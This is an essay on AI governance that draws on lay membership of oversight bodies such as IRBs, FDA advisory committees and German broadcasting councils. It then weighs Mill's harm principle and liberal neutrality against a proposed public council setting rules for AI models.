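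The residents added some requirements that the federal guidelines lacked. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's regulations put representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research and required specific safety measures for workers. Technicians would be the first people infected by anything that escaped, so this is a good example of outsiders noticing an interest that the specialists had overlooked.

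George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board. Wald credited it with "sober judgement". His praise is stronger evidence of the board's legitimacy than a supporter's would be, because people seldom praise a body that decides against them.

The city kept a citizens' group in place afterwards. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three former members of the board advising the new Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review the research broadly. Decades of experience have since shown that the early fears were exaggerated, which supports the decision to allow the work. But the board was only advising a council that had the power to regulate, and it asked the universities to give up little. We therefore don't know how Harvard would have responded if the nine residents had opposed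 the research.

### One outsider on a committee of scientists

American universities and hospitals must get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a research ethics committee, before they do most federally funded research on people. Federal rules require each board to have at least five members, including at least one who works mainly outside science and at least one who has no other tie to the institution. The same person can meet both requirements, and many boards have 15 or more members, so a single outsider may sit among a dozen or more doctors and researchers.

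For *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues taped 17 review board meetings that community members attended at large medical research centres. They also interviewed 15 of the community members and 152 other board members and staff.

A research ethics board usually assigns each proposal to a primary reviewer, who presents it to the others, and sometimes to a second or third reviewer. Lidz and colleagues found that community members were seldom primary reviewers and felt hesitant about the job. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in the same role, but raised confidentiality more often. They spoke up much more when they had no assigned role, mainly about what the consent form told patients. The researchers concluded that these members offered a nonscientist's view more than they represented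 a community.

Having lay members review consent forms is still useful, because a patient who can't understand a form can't really consent, and a specialist may no longer notice which words are hard. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* suggests that lay members see their job the same way. It reports a survey of 28 nonscientists at the National Institutes of Health, 89 percent of whom replied. Nearly three-quarters of those who replied considered the consent document their main duty.

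*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012), a study of research ethics boards at eight of the 25 leading academic medical centres, found that the chair and the primary reviewers did most of the talking. Other members said little, whatever their training. So a lay member's silence may have as much to do with how the board divides its work as with a lack of expertise.

Studies disagree about how scientists treat lay members. Nonscientists at the NIH said that their colleagues listened to them. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reviews earlier work in which others, at academic health centres, felt ill prepared and not respected. Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* covers research in which lay members asked for better initial training and more training later. Training would help, but a member who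 spends years learning to think like the scientists may stop noticing what a patient would notice.

It also isn't clear whom lay members represent. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman (2012) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members and found that boards struggled with this question. A dean filling a seat will tend to ask someone he or she already knows. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* reports that institutions recruit lay members unsystematically, and that some are retired doctors or scientists or have close ties to the university.

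These studies measured participation, so they can't show how often lay members changed a decision. A lay member might also have prompted a researcher to rewrite a form before the meeting, which a recording of the meeting wouldn't capture.

### How consumer representatives vote on new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on many difficult drug applications, then makes the decision itself. By law each committee includes a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that the two committees that review opioids each reserve one of 11 core voting seats for consumers. The FDA invited an average of about 29 members to these committees' 17 most recent meetings, so the consumer's share of the vote could be much smaller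 than one in 11.

Committee members vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) used 5,719 individual votes cast on 416 drugs between 1997 and 2012. The institute belongs to George Mason University's law school, and its board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, but anyone can check the votes against the FDA's transcripts.

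| | Experts | Consumer representatives | Patient representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members | 89 percent | 7 percent | 4 percent |
| Voted for approval, no financial conflict | 62.6 percent | 55.9 percent | 68.2 percent |
| Voted for approval, with a financial conflict | 64.2 percent | 69.0 percent | 85.7 percent |
| Odds of voting for approval compared with experts, all votes | – | 22 percent lower | 34 percent higher |
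| Same comparison, split votes on the same drug | – | 43 percent lower | 124 percent higher |

Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last row is the most informative because it leaves out unanimous votes and accounts for some drugs being better than others. Under the model, if an expert is equally likely to vote for or against a drug, a consumer representative would vote for it about 36 percent of the time and a patient representative about 69 percent.

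These members don't just copy the experts, and they also disagree with each other. Someone with a fatal disease may accept a risk that a healthy consumer wouldn't, and both could fairly claim to speak for the public. An AI council with one seat for "users" and another for "people at risk" could split the same way.

One such vote changes an 11-member committee's recommendation only when the other ten members split evenly. If each of the ten voted for approval independently, at the 62.6 percent rate in the table, that would happen about 18 percent of the time. Real members have read the same trial results, so they agree much more often than independent voters would, and even splits are rarer. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covered 88 meetings and found three ties. A single member would also have been decisive in any vote with a margin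 of one.

In the Searle data, removing all 663 votes by members with a financial conflict changed only five outcomes. Consumer representatives cast fewer votes than those members, so they probably changed few recommendations by voting. The comparison is rough because consumer representatives disagreed with the experts more than conflicted members did.

Lay members may have had more influence by speaking, but the evidence isn't encouraging, at least for patients. *Assessing Perspectivalism in Patient Participation* (2018) analysed the discussion at 163 meetings and concluded that the two programmes it studied didn't do enough to bring patients' experience into those discussions.

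The FDA usually follows its advisory committees. According to RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*, it did so after 262 of 298 votes (88 percent) between 2010 and 2021. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, which covers both drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015, found that the agency disagreed with its committees in 22 percent of cases. Agreement doesn't show that the committees influenced the agency, since its staff look at the same data. The study behind the RAPS figures, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, didn't separately examine what the non-experts' votes contributed.

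The FDA can also avoid advice by not asking for it. It held 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), a researcher said that the agency had cancelled nearly all such meetings under the current administration, and had convened ad hoc panels whose members seemed committed to the administration's favourite causes. Consumer representatives have no influence if the committees don't meet, and members of an AI council would have the same problem if it could only answer questions from a developer or a minister.

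### Who pays the consumer's organisation?

The FDA screens committee members for their own financial interests, but it has paid less attention to the organisations behind the lay members. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022 in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026). At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. For consumer representatives alone, the figure was 17 percent. At 11 percent of meetings, the company whose drug was under review was a donor to such a group. Representatives often didn't disclose their link to the group at the meeting.

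Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the money affected votes. In the Searle data, consumer representatives with a direct financial conflict voted for approval more often than those without one, but there were only about 30 such votes. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), Cooper and Golec found a weak link between conflicts and approval votes across all members, and the link turned negative when they defined conflicts more broadly. An earlier version of their paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found stronger evidence that ties to advocacy groups and level of expertise affect how members vote. It also found that excluding members with conflicts sharply reduced the committees' average expertise.

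Consumer groups have a different complaint, that some of the consumer representatives don't represent consumers. The Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition (2023) objected that a medical writer whose employer worked for drug companies had filled a consumer seat. The FDA's own criteria make such choices more likely. As the National Center for Health Research's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* explains, the agency wants someone who is active in a consumer or community organisation and can also analyse technical data. Few people outside the industry have both qualifications. An AI council that required its public members to understand model evaluations would soon be considering former employees of AI developers for those seats.

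### Political parties and Germany's broadcasting councils

Germany gives organised groups many more seats. Each public broadcaster has a council of representatives from churches, trade unions, employers, charities and other associations. The council is meant to keep the broadcaster under the control of society rather than the government. ZDF, one of the two national public television networks, was founded by a treaty between the states. It had a television council of 77 members and a smaller administrative council that supervised the management.

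Politicians still dominated both bodies. State governments held 16 of the 77 seats, political parties 12, the federal government three and local authorities three, for a total of 34, or 44 percent. The state premiers also chose who took many of the other seats, from lists of names that associations submitted. Members formed two informal "circles of friends", one close to the Christian Democrats and the other to the Social Democrats. These circles discussed votes before the official meetings, so a delegate from a union or a sports federation could arrive having already agreed to a party's position.

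In 2009 ZDF's administrative council refused to renew the contract of the network's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, although its director wanted to keep him. Roland Koch, the Christian Democratic premier of Hesse, led the opposition to Brender. The states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg challenged the rules on ZDF's councils in the Federal Constitutional Court.

The court ruled on 25 March 2014 that the rules violated the freedom of broadcasting. It capped members from government and the parties at one third of each body. The cap matters because some important decisions needed a three-fifths majority, so any group with more than 40 percent of the seats could block them. The court also barred governments from decisively influencing the choice of the remaining members, and required rules to keep those members independent of the state. It wanted membership to reflect a wide range of society,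 including smaller groups, and to change as society changed. It also required the councils to be more open about their work. One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought the ruling left politicians with too large a role.

The states cut the television council to 60 members, 20 of them from government, and removed the parties' own seats. The circles of friends survived because a member nominated by a bishop can still belong to a party, and a quota cannot easily prevent members who agree from talking before a meeting.

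Few groups in Germany had an obvious reason to capture the whole council. The political parties did, and they already had members in most of the organisations that sent delegates. Developers and governments would both have a reason to capture a council overseeing AI.

### What would be different for AI?

Lay members had the clearest influence where they were a majority, as in Cambridge and on the HFEA, and the least where only one or two sat among specialists. These bodies had different jobs, so the proportion of lay members may not fully explain the difference. But a single public seat on a technical AI board would closely resemble the arrangement in which lay members had the least influence.

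The most obvious difference between these fields and AI is speed. The mitochondrial decision took more than four years from consultation to licence, and Cambridge had a moratorium while its residents learned the subject. Some current proposals would give an AI reviewer 30 days. The HFEA handles routine cases quickly because Parliament and the members settled the principles in advance and left staff to apply them, and an AI council could work the same way. But the 14-day rule had an advantage that an AI rule probably wouldn't. Until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week, so for 25 years the rule forbade something that scientists couldn't do. Once they came close to the limit, some began asking to extend it. A limit on what AI models may do could face the same pressure within months.

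If an AI council met in secret, outsiders would find it harder to judge its members. FDA committees publish transcripts, so researchers can see how consumer representatives vote. An AI developer has commercial reasons to keep its test results private, and some results could help an attacker. Laypeople on research ethics committees already work with confidential material, but outsiders learned how little some of them spoke only because the committees let researchers record the meetings. An AI council could also record its private meetings and release the recordings once the information was no longer dangerous.

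The HFEA oversees more than 100 clinics, and most of its decisions affect only one of them. An AI council would oversee perhaps five companies. It could get to know each one well, as Cambridge's board did with the local universities, but every refusal would be national news with billions of dollars at stake, and a minister who appoints the members would hear about it the same day. An AI council would therefore need better protection from ministers than the HFEA has.

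None of these bodies could control what happened abroad. In 2016, before Britain had licensed anyone to use mitochondrial donation, a New York fertility doctor announced that a boy had been born by a version of the technique. The doctor had treated the parents, a couple from Jordan, in Mexico and told a reporter that there were no rules there. That procedure required the parents to travel and produced one child, whereas an open AI model that a council in one country rejects can reach users there within minutes of its release in another.

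## Would a council impose its values on the people who use AI?

Most people never deal with a fertility authority. A council with power over AI developers could affect the answers hundreds of millions of adults get in private when they ask a model about leaving a religion, having an affair, taking a legal drug or voting for an unpopular party. Adults disagree about all of these. If council members decide which answers are allowed, they replace the user's judgement with their own, although they don't know the user and the user can't vote them out.

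### The case for leaving adults alone

The best-known statement of this objection is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to stop him from harming other people. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The principle limits the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties, but others may still advise the person, argue with him or beg him to stop. Mill didn't apply it to children.

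Mill gave a practical reason for the principle. Ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Officials have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and they may misapply even the correct ones. So when the public interferes in private conduct, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". An AI council would be especially prone to this mistake, because it would write one rule for millions of conversations that its members will never read.

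In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant objected even to a kind ruler. He called a government that treats its subjects as children, and decides for them how they ought to be happy, "the greatest conceivable despotism". He thought people were entitled to seek happiness in their own way as long as they left others the same liberty. On this view, learning more about users wouldn't give a council the right to interfere.

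Philosophers call such interference paternalism, which means restricting a person's choice for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) distinguishes a pure form from an impure one. Pure paternalism restricts the same people it protects, as a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets does. Impure paternalism also restricts other people, as a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. An AI council would usually practise the impure form, since it would give orders to developers. Its defenders can't escape the objection by saying that it only regulates companies. Mill rejected this defence when several American states banned the sale of alcohol, arguing that the ban infringed the buyer's liberty as much as forbidding him to drink would have.

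Liberal neutrality is the principle that public power shouldn't favour one view of the good life over others. In *Liberalism* (1978), Ronald Dworkin made it central to his account of what liberals believe. *Justice and human good* explains the reasoning behind it, which is that a legitimate state doesn't force people to comply with values they could reasonably reject, and should treat disputes about how to live much as it treats disputes about religion. Rawls, in *Justice as Fairness* (1985), traced the idea to the Wars of Religion after the Reformation, when Europeans learned to share a state with people whose beliefs they thought damnable. A council that made every model discourage or encourage divorce would violate this principle.

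Users can also switch developers more easily than they can avoid a council's rules. If one developer's model won't discuss assisted dying, a user can try another, but if a council forbids every developer to allow the discussion, the user has no lawful alternative, except perhaps an open model downloaded before the ruling.

### Altman's argument from agency

Sam Altman made a related argument in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of "people having the agency". According to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said he wouldn't trade broad access for a guarantee of no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm. He added that shutting people out of the technology's power is another way for AI to go horribly wrong.

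Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* quotes Altman describing the view he rejects, in which a single San Francisco laboratory keeps the technology and works out "how to dole out the benefits". No prominent supporter of a council proposes that, but Altman's complaint would also apply to a council that decided who may use which capabilities, because it too would be doling out benefits.

His examples don't fit Mill's principle well, though. The victim of a hack or a scam didn't choose the risk, so the agency being protected is someone else's. Mill held that once conduct harms other people, society has jurisdiction over it and may ask whether interfering would do more good than harm. Sometimes it wouldn't, as when the winner of a competitive exam hurts the losers and society rightly allows it. Altman could therefore be right that the benefits of broad access outweigh the harm from scams,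 but on Mill's account society should make that judgment, and Altman's company makes money from broad access.

Austin makes roughly this point when she replies that nobody elected Altman to make the choice. She also claims that the vast majority of people wouldn't accept his trade. The polls she cites show support for regulation and safety standards, but they don't measure how many scams people would tolerate in return for a better doctor or tutor.

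Altman would accept "bounded risks", meaning risks that people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". He therefore agrees with supporters of a narrow council about the worst cases, but not about who should decide which risks are bounded.

### Developers already choose values for their users

Supporters of a council reply that every model reflects someone's values, and that without a council a few companies would choose them. Developers decide what a model refuses, how bluntly it speaks and which opinions it treats as reasonable, and they write many of these decisions into a model constitution. Frazier argues that whoever shapes the constitution shapes the model, and that a small number of private actors now hold this power.

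Developers are sometimes uncomfortable making moral decisions for their users. In October 2025, while defending a plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". But OpenAI still had to decide whether adults could have those conversations, and it could later change that decision without asking them.

A council wouldn't necessarily make models stricter. Meta's Oversight Board has ordered the company to restore many posts that it had removed. An AI council might find that a model refuses ordinary questions about contraception or the history of a war, and tell the developer to fix this.

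The reply is correct, but it doesn't establish that a council should choose the values. Neutrality is required of those who hold public power. A religious publisher may refuse to print atheist books, but a state agency may not make every publisher refuse. Similarly, a developer may sell a pious model or an irreverent one. A council with legal authority could require every model to be pious, which no single company can do, so it has to meet a stricter standard than the companies it oversees.

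Being able to switch models protects users less than the number of companies suggests. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the responses of 21 leading models. A user who dislikes the outlook of one model may therefore find much the same outlook in the next, and many people use whichever model their employer or school has bought. Switching still gives users some protection, which a single rule for all developers would remove.

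### Help with a biological weapon

Whether Mill's harm principle permits interference depends on how people use a model. Suppose a user asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The people who might die haven't consented to the risk, and no warning would let them avoid it, so the principle permits interference. Neutrality permits it too, because people of any religion, or none, can want to avoid dying in an epidemic.

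Mill wrote that the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Because they also buy it for useful purposes, he suggested that sellers instead record each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. An AI council could similarly let verified researchers get answers that a model refuses to give anonymous users. But Mill's register would work mainly by helping the police catch a poisoner afterwards, and catching someone who has started an epidemic does little good. For the most dangerous requests, a council could reasonably require models to refuse everyone outside a secure laboratory.

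Mill also gives a good argument for lay members in this case. He thought majorities were right more often about duties to others than about private conduct. On duties to others, people judge their own interests, whereas on private conduct public opinion is at best "some people's opinion of what is good or bad for other people". A bus driver on the council considering how much epidemic risk to accept would be judging a risk to herself.

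A council should take seriously his further warning that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom could be useful to some criminal. Barring a model from explaining how viruses enter cells deprives biology students of useful help, and it makes nobody safer if the explanation is already in textbooks. But a council has its strongest claim to authority here if it limits its rules to help that goes well beyond textbooks.

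### Frank advice about a legal but risky drug

Suppose instead that an adult asks how much kratom to take. Kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, is legal in much of the United States. The risk falls mainly on the person asking. Mill held that people must be free to advise one another to do anything they are free to do, so a council that followed him wouldn't make the model refuse.

A council could require AI models to warn users about dangers. Mill thought the state could make sellers label poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is dangerous. He rejected requiring a medical certificate for every purchase, because that would make a useful product expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He would probably have disliked a rule that, when users ask about something dangerous, the model must send them to a doctor and say no more.

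A council could also insist on accuracy. Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Someone who asks for a relatively safe dose doesn't want an invented one, so a rule against guessing doses serves his own purpose. This is close to soft paternalism, which Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines as the view that paternalism is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism draws a similar line. Hard paternalism would also stop a man who knew the bridge was dangerous and wanted to cross anyway.

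Frank advice could lead to more injuries even if it makes the drug safer for each person who takes it. Suppose 10,000 people would take the drug without advice, and 4 in 1,000 of them would come to serious harm, which makes 40 people. Advice halves the risk to 2 in 1,000, but it also reassures people, so more of them take the drug. If 15,000 people take it, 30 come to harm, but if 25,000 take it, 50 do. A council that only counted injuries would allow the advice in the first case and forbid it in the second. Mill's principle would allow it in both, because the additional victims were adults who knew the risk.

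These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Dworkin's point about Mill. Dworkin finds two arguments in *On Liberty*. One is that interference usually does more harm than good. This creates only a presumption against interference, which the second case would overcome. The other argument is that free choice has an absolute value, and only someone who accepts this argument has a reason to forbid a council from ever looking at the injuries.

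Some requests about the same drug do involve a risk to other people, as when a school bus driver asks how much he can take before a shift. Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, though not simply for being drunk, and a model could make the same distinction. Mill wouldn't have let a council justify restrictions by the general harm drug use does to society, because he thought society could bear that harm for the sake of freedom.

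Anthropic's 2026 constitution tells Claude to generally err on the side of the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user, which is close to Mill's view. A council that required Claude to refuse in such cases would be more paternalistic than the company it oversaw.

### A companion chatbot for a lonely adult

Suppose a man spends most evenings talking to a companion chatbot. He harms nobody, and he knows better than a council does whether the conversation is worth having. Mill would let the man's sister tell him to get out more, but wouldn't let a council cap his hours. Mill opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation because he thought this treated working people as children.

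A council might justify overriding a user's choice by citing an exception in Mill's passage about the bridge. Mill wouldn't let a person decide whether to cross while in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection, and some people who depend heavily on a chatbot may be in such a state. But if the council accepts heavy use as proof that a user can't reflect, it can apply the exception to anyone whose habits it dislikes. It would need better evidence, such as that a user has repeatedly tried to stop and failed.

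A stronger argument concerns the company. Mill set out the arguments for and against punishing people who make a living by encouraging a harmful habit, such as the keeper of a gambling house, but declined to decide. He was firmer about alcohol. Because sellers gain from drunkenness, he thought the state was justified in restricting them and demanding guarantees from them. A council could reason similarly and forbid a developer to train a companion to make users feel guilty when they say goodnight, while leaving the man free to talk until morning.

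Mill also thought that someone who encourages another person to build his plans on a continuing relationship takes on new moral obligations towards him. He was writing about marriage, but the same applies to a developer that sells companionship and then withdraws the model. Requiring the developer to give notice before withdrawing it wouldn't restrict the user.

Rules about what the companion should encourage are much harder to defend. Suppose council members want it to urge users to make human friends. Many people would think this good advice, but a contented recluse could reasonably reject it, and he hurts no one by living alone. The advice would be tolerable as a default he could switch off, but making it compulsory would impose the members' view of a good life on him. A council has the weakest claim to authority when it acts only because its members find someone's life sad.

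### Would a narrow remit stay narrow?

A council that dealt only with severe harms to third parties would avoid most of these problems. Objectors reply that its remit would grow. Pope, a legal scholar who defends some hard paternalism, lists this slippery slope among the standard objections to hard paternalism and distinguishes a logical form from an empirical one. In the logical form, the principle that justifies the first restriction also justifies the next. In the empirical form, a sound principle exists, but officials under pressure ignore it.

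A council could impose its values by treating an unpopular opinion as harm to democracy, or companion chatbots as harm to the social fabric. Mill criticised a similar argument from the 1850s, when the secretary of an English temperance society wanted to ban the liquor trade. The secretary said a "broad and impassable barrier" separated his principles from bigotry, since he would leave thought and conscience alone. But he also argued that the trade violated his "social rights" by creating disorder, costing him taxes and surrounding him with moral danger. Mill replied that this reasoning gave everyone a right to perfect behaviour from everyone else.

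The people who run a successful institution tend to see further uses for it. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, at first heard appeals only about posts that Meta had removed. In 2021 it began hearing appeals about posts Meta had left up, and in 2026 it was seeking a role in AI. These steps may all have been sensible, and Meta had to agree to the changes in the Board's work on its platforms.

The best way to keep a council from imposing its values is probably to limit it to a short list of named harms, such as weapons capable of mass casualties and attacks on hospitals or power grids. Mill's test of "definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" is a reasonable standard for adding to the list. If only a legislature could add entries, and they expired unless the legislature renewed them, the council would have to argue publicly for more power. A fixed list does have a real drawback, because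 it would sometimes be out of date when a new danger appeared.

A remit this narrow would also disappoint many people who want humanities scholars on a council, because it leaves out companionship, education and most of the other subjects they want to discuss. The council could still advise on those subjects. Mill's distinction between compulsion and persuasion suggests that the council's decisions should be binding where a model's use endangers others and advisory where it affects only the user.

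### Rules about procedure

A council could also leave most of a model's values up to its developer and regulate how the developer chooses and applies them. It might require each developer to publish its rules on refusal, tell users when the model is withholding something instead of quietly giving a worse answer, and give users a way to appeal. These rules could be useful to people with different values, such as Catholics and atheists. They would also make it easier to switch models, since users could compare them first.

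The philosopher Michael Sandel doubts that a public body can always stay neutral on moral questions. His review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (Sandel, 1994) describes the case for neutrality, which is that basing rights on one idea of the good "would impose on some the values of others". He then recalls the 1858 debates, in which Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on slavery and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln answered that this was reasonable only if slavery wasn't a grave wrong. A council that checked only procedure would have to accept a rule that let a model help stalkers find their victims, as long as the rule was published and consistently applied, so the council also needs some list of forbidden harms.

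### Several constitutions and adjustable models

Frazier's plan for three approved constitutions would reduce imposition by offering a choice, but a limited one. People who disagree about five yes-or-no questions can hold 32 combinations of views (2⁵), and three constitutions can match at most three. Government agencies would also make the choice, so someone applying for a benefit would deal with whichever model the agency had bought.

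User settings allow more variety. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and lets them tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of danger. A council could fix the outer limits and require developers to offer a decent range of settings within them. Most people probably won't change the settings, so whoever picks the defaults keeps a lot of influence. Asking new users a few questions about their preferences would reduce that influence. Adult-only settings also require some way to check age, which reduces users' privacy.

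A council that required AI models to reflect plural values would have to say what it meant by "plural". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three meanings. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, a model could set out the main reasonable answers, answer from a perspective the user has chosen (such as Buddhism), or give each answer as often as people in some population give it. For the first option, someone would have to decide which answers count as reasonable, and that person would have much of the power that objectors to a council fear.

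Research from 2025 suggests that developers would have to change how they train models. Developers usually learn people's preferences by showing them several answers from a model and asking which they like best. Zhang and colleagues found that these answers tend to be so similar that people can't express a preference for anything different. The researchers got better results by prompting a model to write deliberately contrasting answers, and they published almost 200,000 comparisons that other developers can use. Sorensen and colleagues report in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant often makes it worse at adapting to new preferences from examples. A setting labelled "traditional" may therefore change a model's tone more than its values.

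How developers combine people's opinions also matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate models' answers. Training that preserved disagreement among the raters reduced toxic answers by about 53 percent more than training on the majority's ratings. Toxicity is only one measure, and people disagree about what counts as toxic, but the result shows that taking a majority vote isn't a neutral technical step.

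These methods haven't solved the problem in the products people use, since The Economist still found some models more secular than any society in its comparison. A council could ask developers to repeat such comparisons for every release and publish the results. It wouldn't have to decide how religious a model should be.

### Supermajority rules

A council could also require more than a simple majority to restrict anything. Suppose 12 members are chosen by lottery from a public in which 40 percent want models to refuse to give frank advice about drugs. If members vote as they would have before joining, supporters of the ban have about a 16 percent chance of getting the seven votes needed for a simple majority. With a two-thirds rule they need eight votes, and the chance falls to about 6 percent.

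The rule also makes popular restrictions harder to pass. One that 60 percent of the public favoured would get eight votes only about 44 percent of the time. That seems acceptable for rules about private conduct, but not for rules about help with biological weapons, where five members could stop the other seven from acting. A council might therefore reserve the higher threshold for matters outside its list of severe harms. The effect reverses if models have to refuse until the council gives permission, because lifting a refusal would then take a supermajority.

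No voting rule protects a small minority from nearly everyone else. Mill imagined a country whose Muslim majority banned pork out of sincere disgust. The ban would pass even if it needed two-thirds or nine-tenths of the vote. He thought the only sound objection was that the public has no business interfering in what other people eat, which is an argument for limiting what a council may decide.

### Is human rights law a neutral standard?

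A council could also try to keep its members' own opinions out of its decisions by relying on international human rights law, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Yoshino and Lemos suggest this for AI developers and describe the law's values as already accepted worldwide. They also relay Suzanne Nossel's criticism that Claude's constitution doesn't recognise the rights of Claude's users. The constitution does give users some protections that businesses building on Claude can't remove. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. But these protections are instructions to the model, and users have no way to enforce them.

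Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main text on expression, protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to speak. A government that restricts this freedom must do so by a clear law, for one of a few listed purposes, and no more than necessary. The treaty binds governments, but under United Nations principles from 2011, companies should respect the same rights. Applied to kratom, the test leads to roughly the same conclusion as Mill's argument. Protecting health is a listed purpose, but a warning restricts the user less than a refusal, so the council would have to explain why a warning wasn't enough.

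However, the listed purposes go beyond preventing harm to others and include protecting "public health or morals". A council that wanted models to avoid the subject of sex could cite the treaty, although the United Nations committee that interprets it says restrictions based on morals must not derive from a single tradition.

Critics have long doubted that human rights are neutral between cultures. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that a universal declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. When the United Nations adopted the declaration the next year, no country voted against it, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to a right to change one's religion. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but never ratified it.

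Defenders point out that the declaration's leading drafters included Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon. Chang argued for leaving God and nature out of the text so that people with different beliefs could accept it for their own reasons. More than 170 countries have since joined the covenant, many with no Western tradition. Governments often join treaties they don't intend to keep, so joining is better evidence of agreement on the words than on what they require.

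The Board's own work shows how widely the words can be interpreted. In 2023 it overturned Meta's removal of two Instagram posts that showed transgender and non-binary people with bare chests. Citing human rights standards, it recommended nudity rules that don't depend on sex or gender. Many religious users would reject that conclusion. The Board could answer that it reasoned from a public standard and not from its members' taste, and that no rule on nudity could suit everyone. Rawls made a similar concession when he claimed neutrality of aim for his own theory but not neutrality of effect. Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* rejects the ideal of neutrality altogether.

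Human rights law is still less partial than the ethical views of 12 or 15 people. A council would do better to use that law to limit what the council may forbid than to draw values from it for models to promote. Members who wanted models to stop discussing bare chests, kratom or divorce would then have to show why a milder measure wouldn't work.

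## What would a council do to innovation and competition?

A council that left users' private choices alone would still cost AI developers money and take up their time. Critics expect it to lead to worse decisions than a market would, delay useful inventions, protect the largest companies and help China. Each objection has some merit, but how much depends on what the council decides and which developers it covers.

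### Can a committee know enough?

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that no committee could gather the knowledge an economy needs, because millions of people each hold a small part of it. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a shipper who makes his living by filling half-empty steamers. A central board can't collect what the shipper knows, because the details change daily and statistics leave most of them out. Hayek would let the "man on the spot" decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about everyone else. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin without knowing why.

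A council deciding whether a developer may release a model would have a similar problem, because its members would hear much more about known dangers than about uses nobody has tried yet. A clinic might want the model to sort referral letters, and a farmer might want help with a sick goat, but neither is likely to write to the council.

The usual reply is that prices reflect only what buyers and sellers gain and lose. If a tin smelter poisons a river, the price of tin won't include the damage unless the law makes the smelter pay for it. Similarly, the price of an AI subscription doesn't include the losses of patients when someone uses the model to attack their hospital.

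Liability law can make a company pay for some of this harm, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. A company with $1 trillion in assets can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it may release a model that is expected to do more harm than good.

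Hayek also conceded that "suitably chosen experts" may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. How much a model helps a person make a pathogen is largely a scientific question, so his argument is weak against a council that tests for a few severe dangers. It is much stronger against a council that decides which AI products people need or sets the pace of the whole industry, because that council would have to know the value of every use it postponed.

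### Innovation without prior permission

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2016), a policy analyst then at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that regulators should bear the burden of proof. Under permissionless innovation, people may experiment with a new technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society deals with other problems as they appear. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which requires inventors to show that a technology is harmless before anyone may use it.

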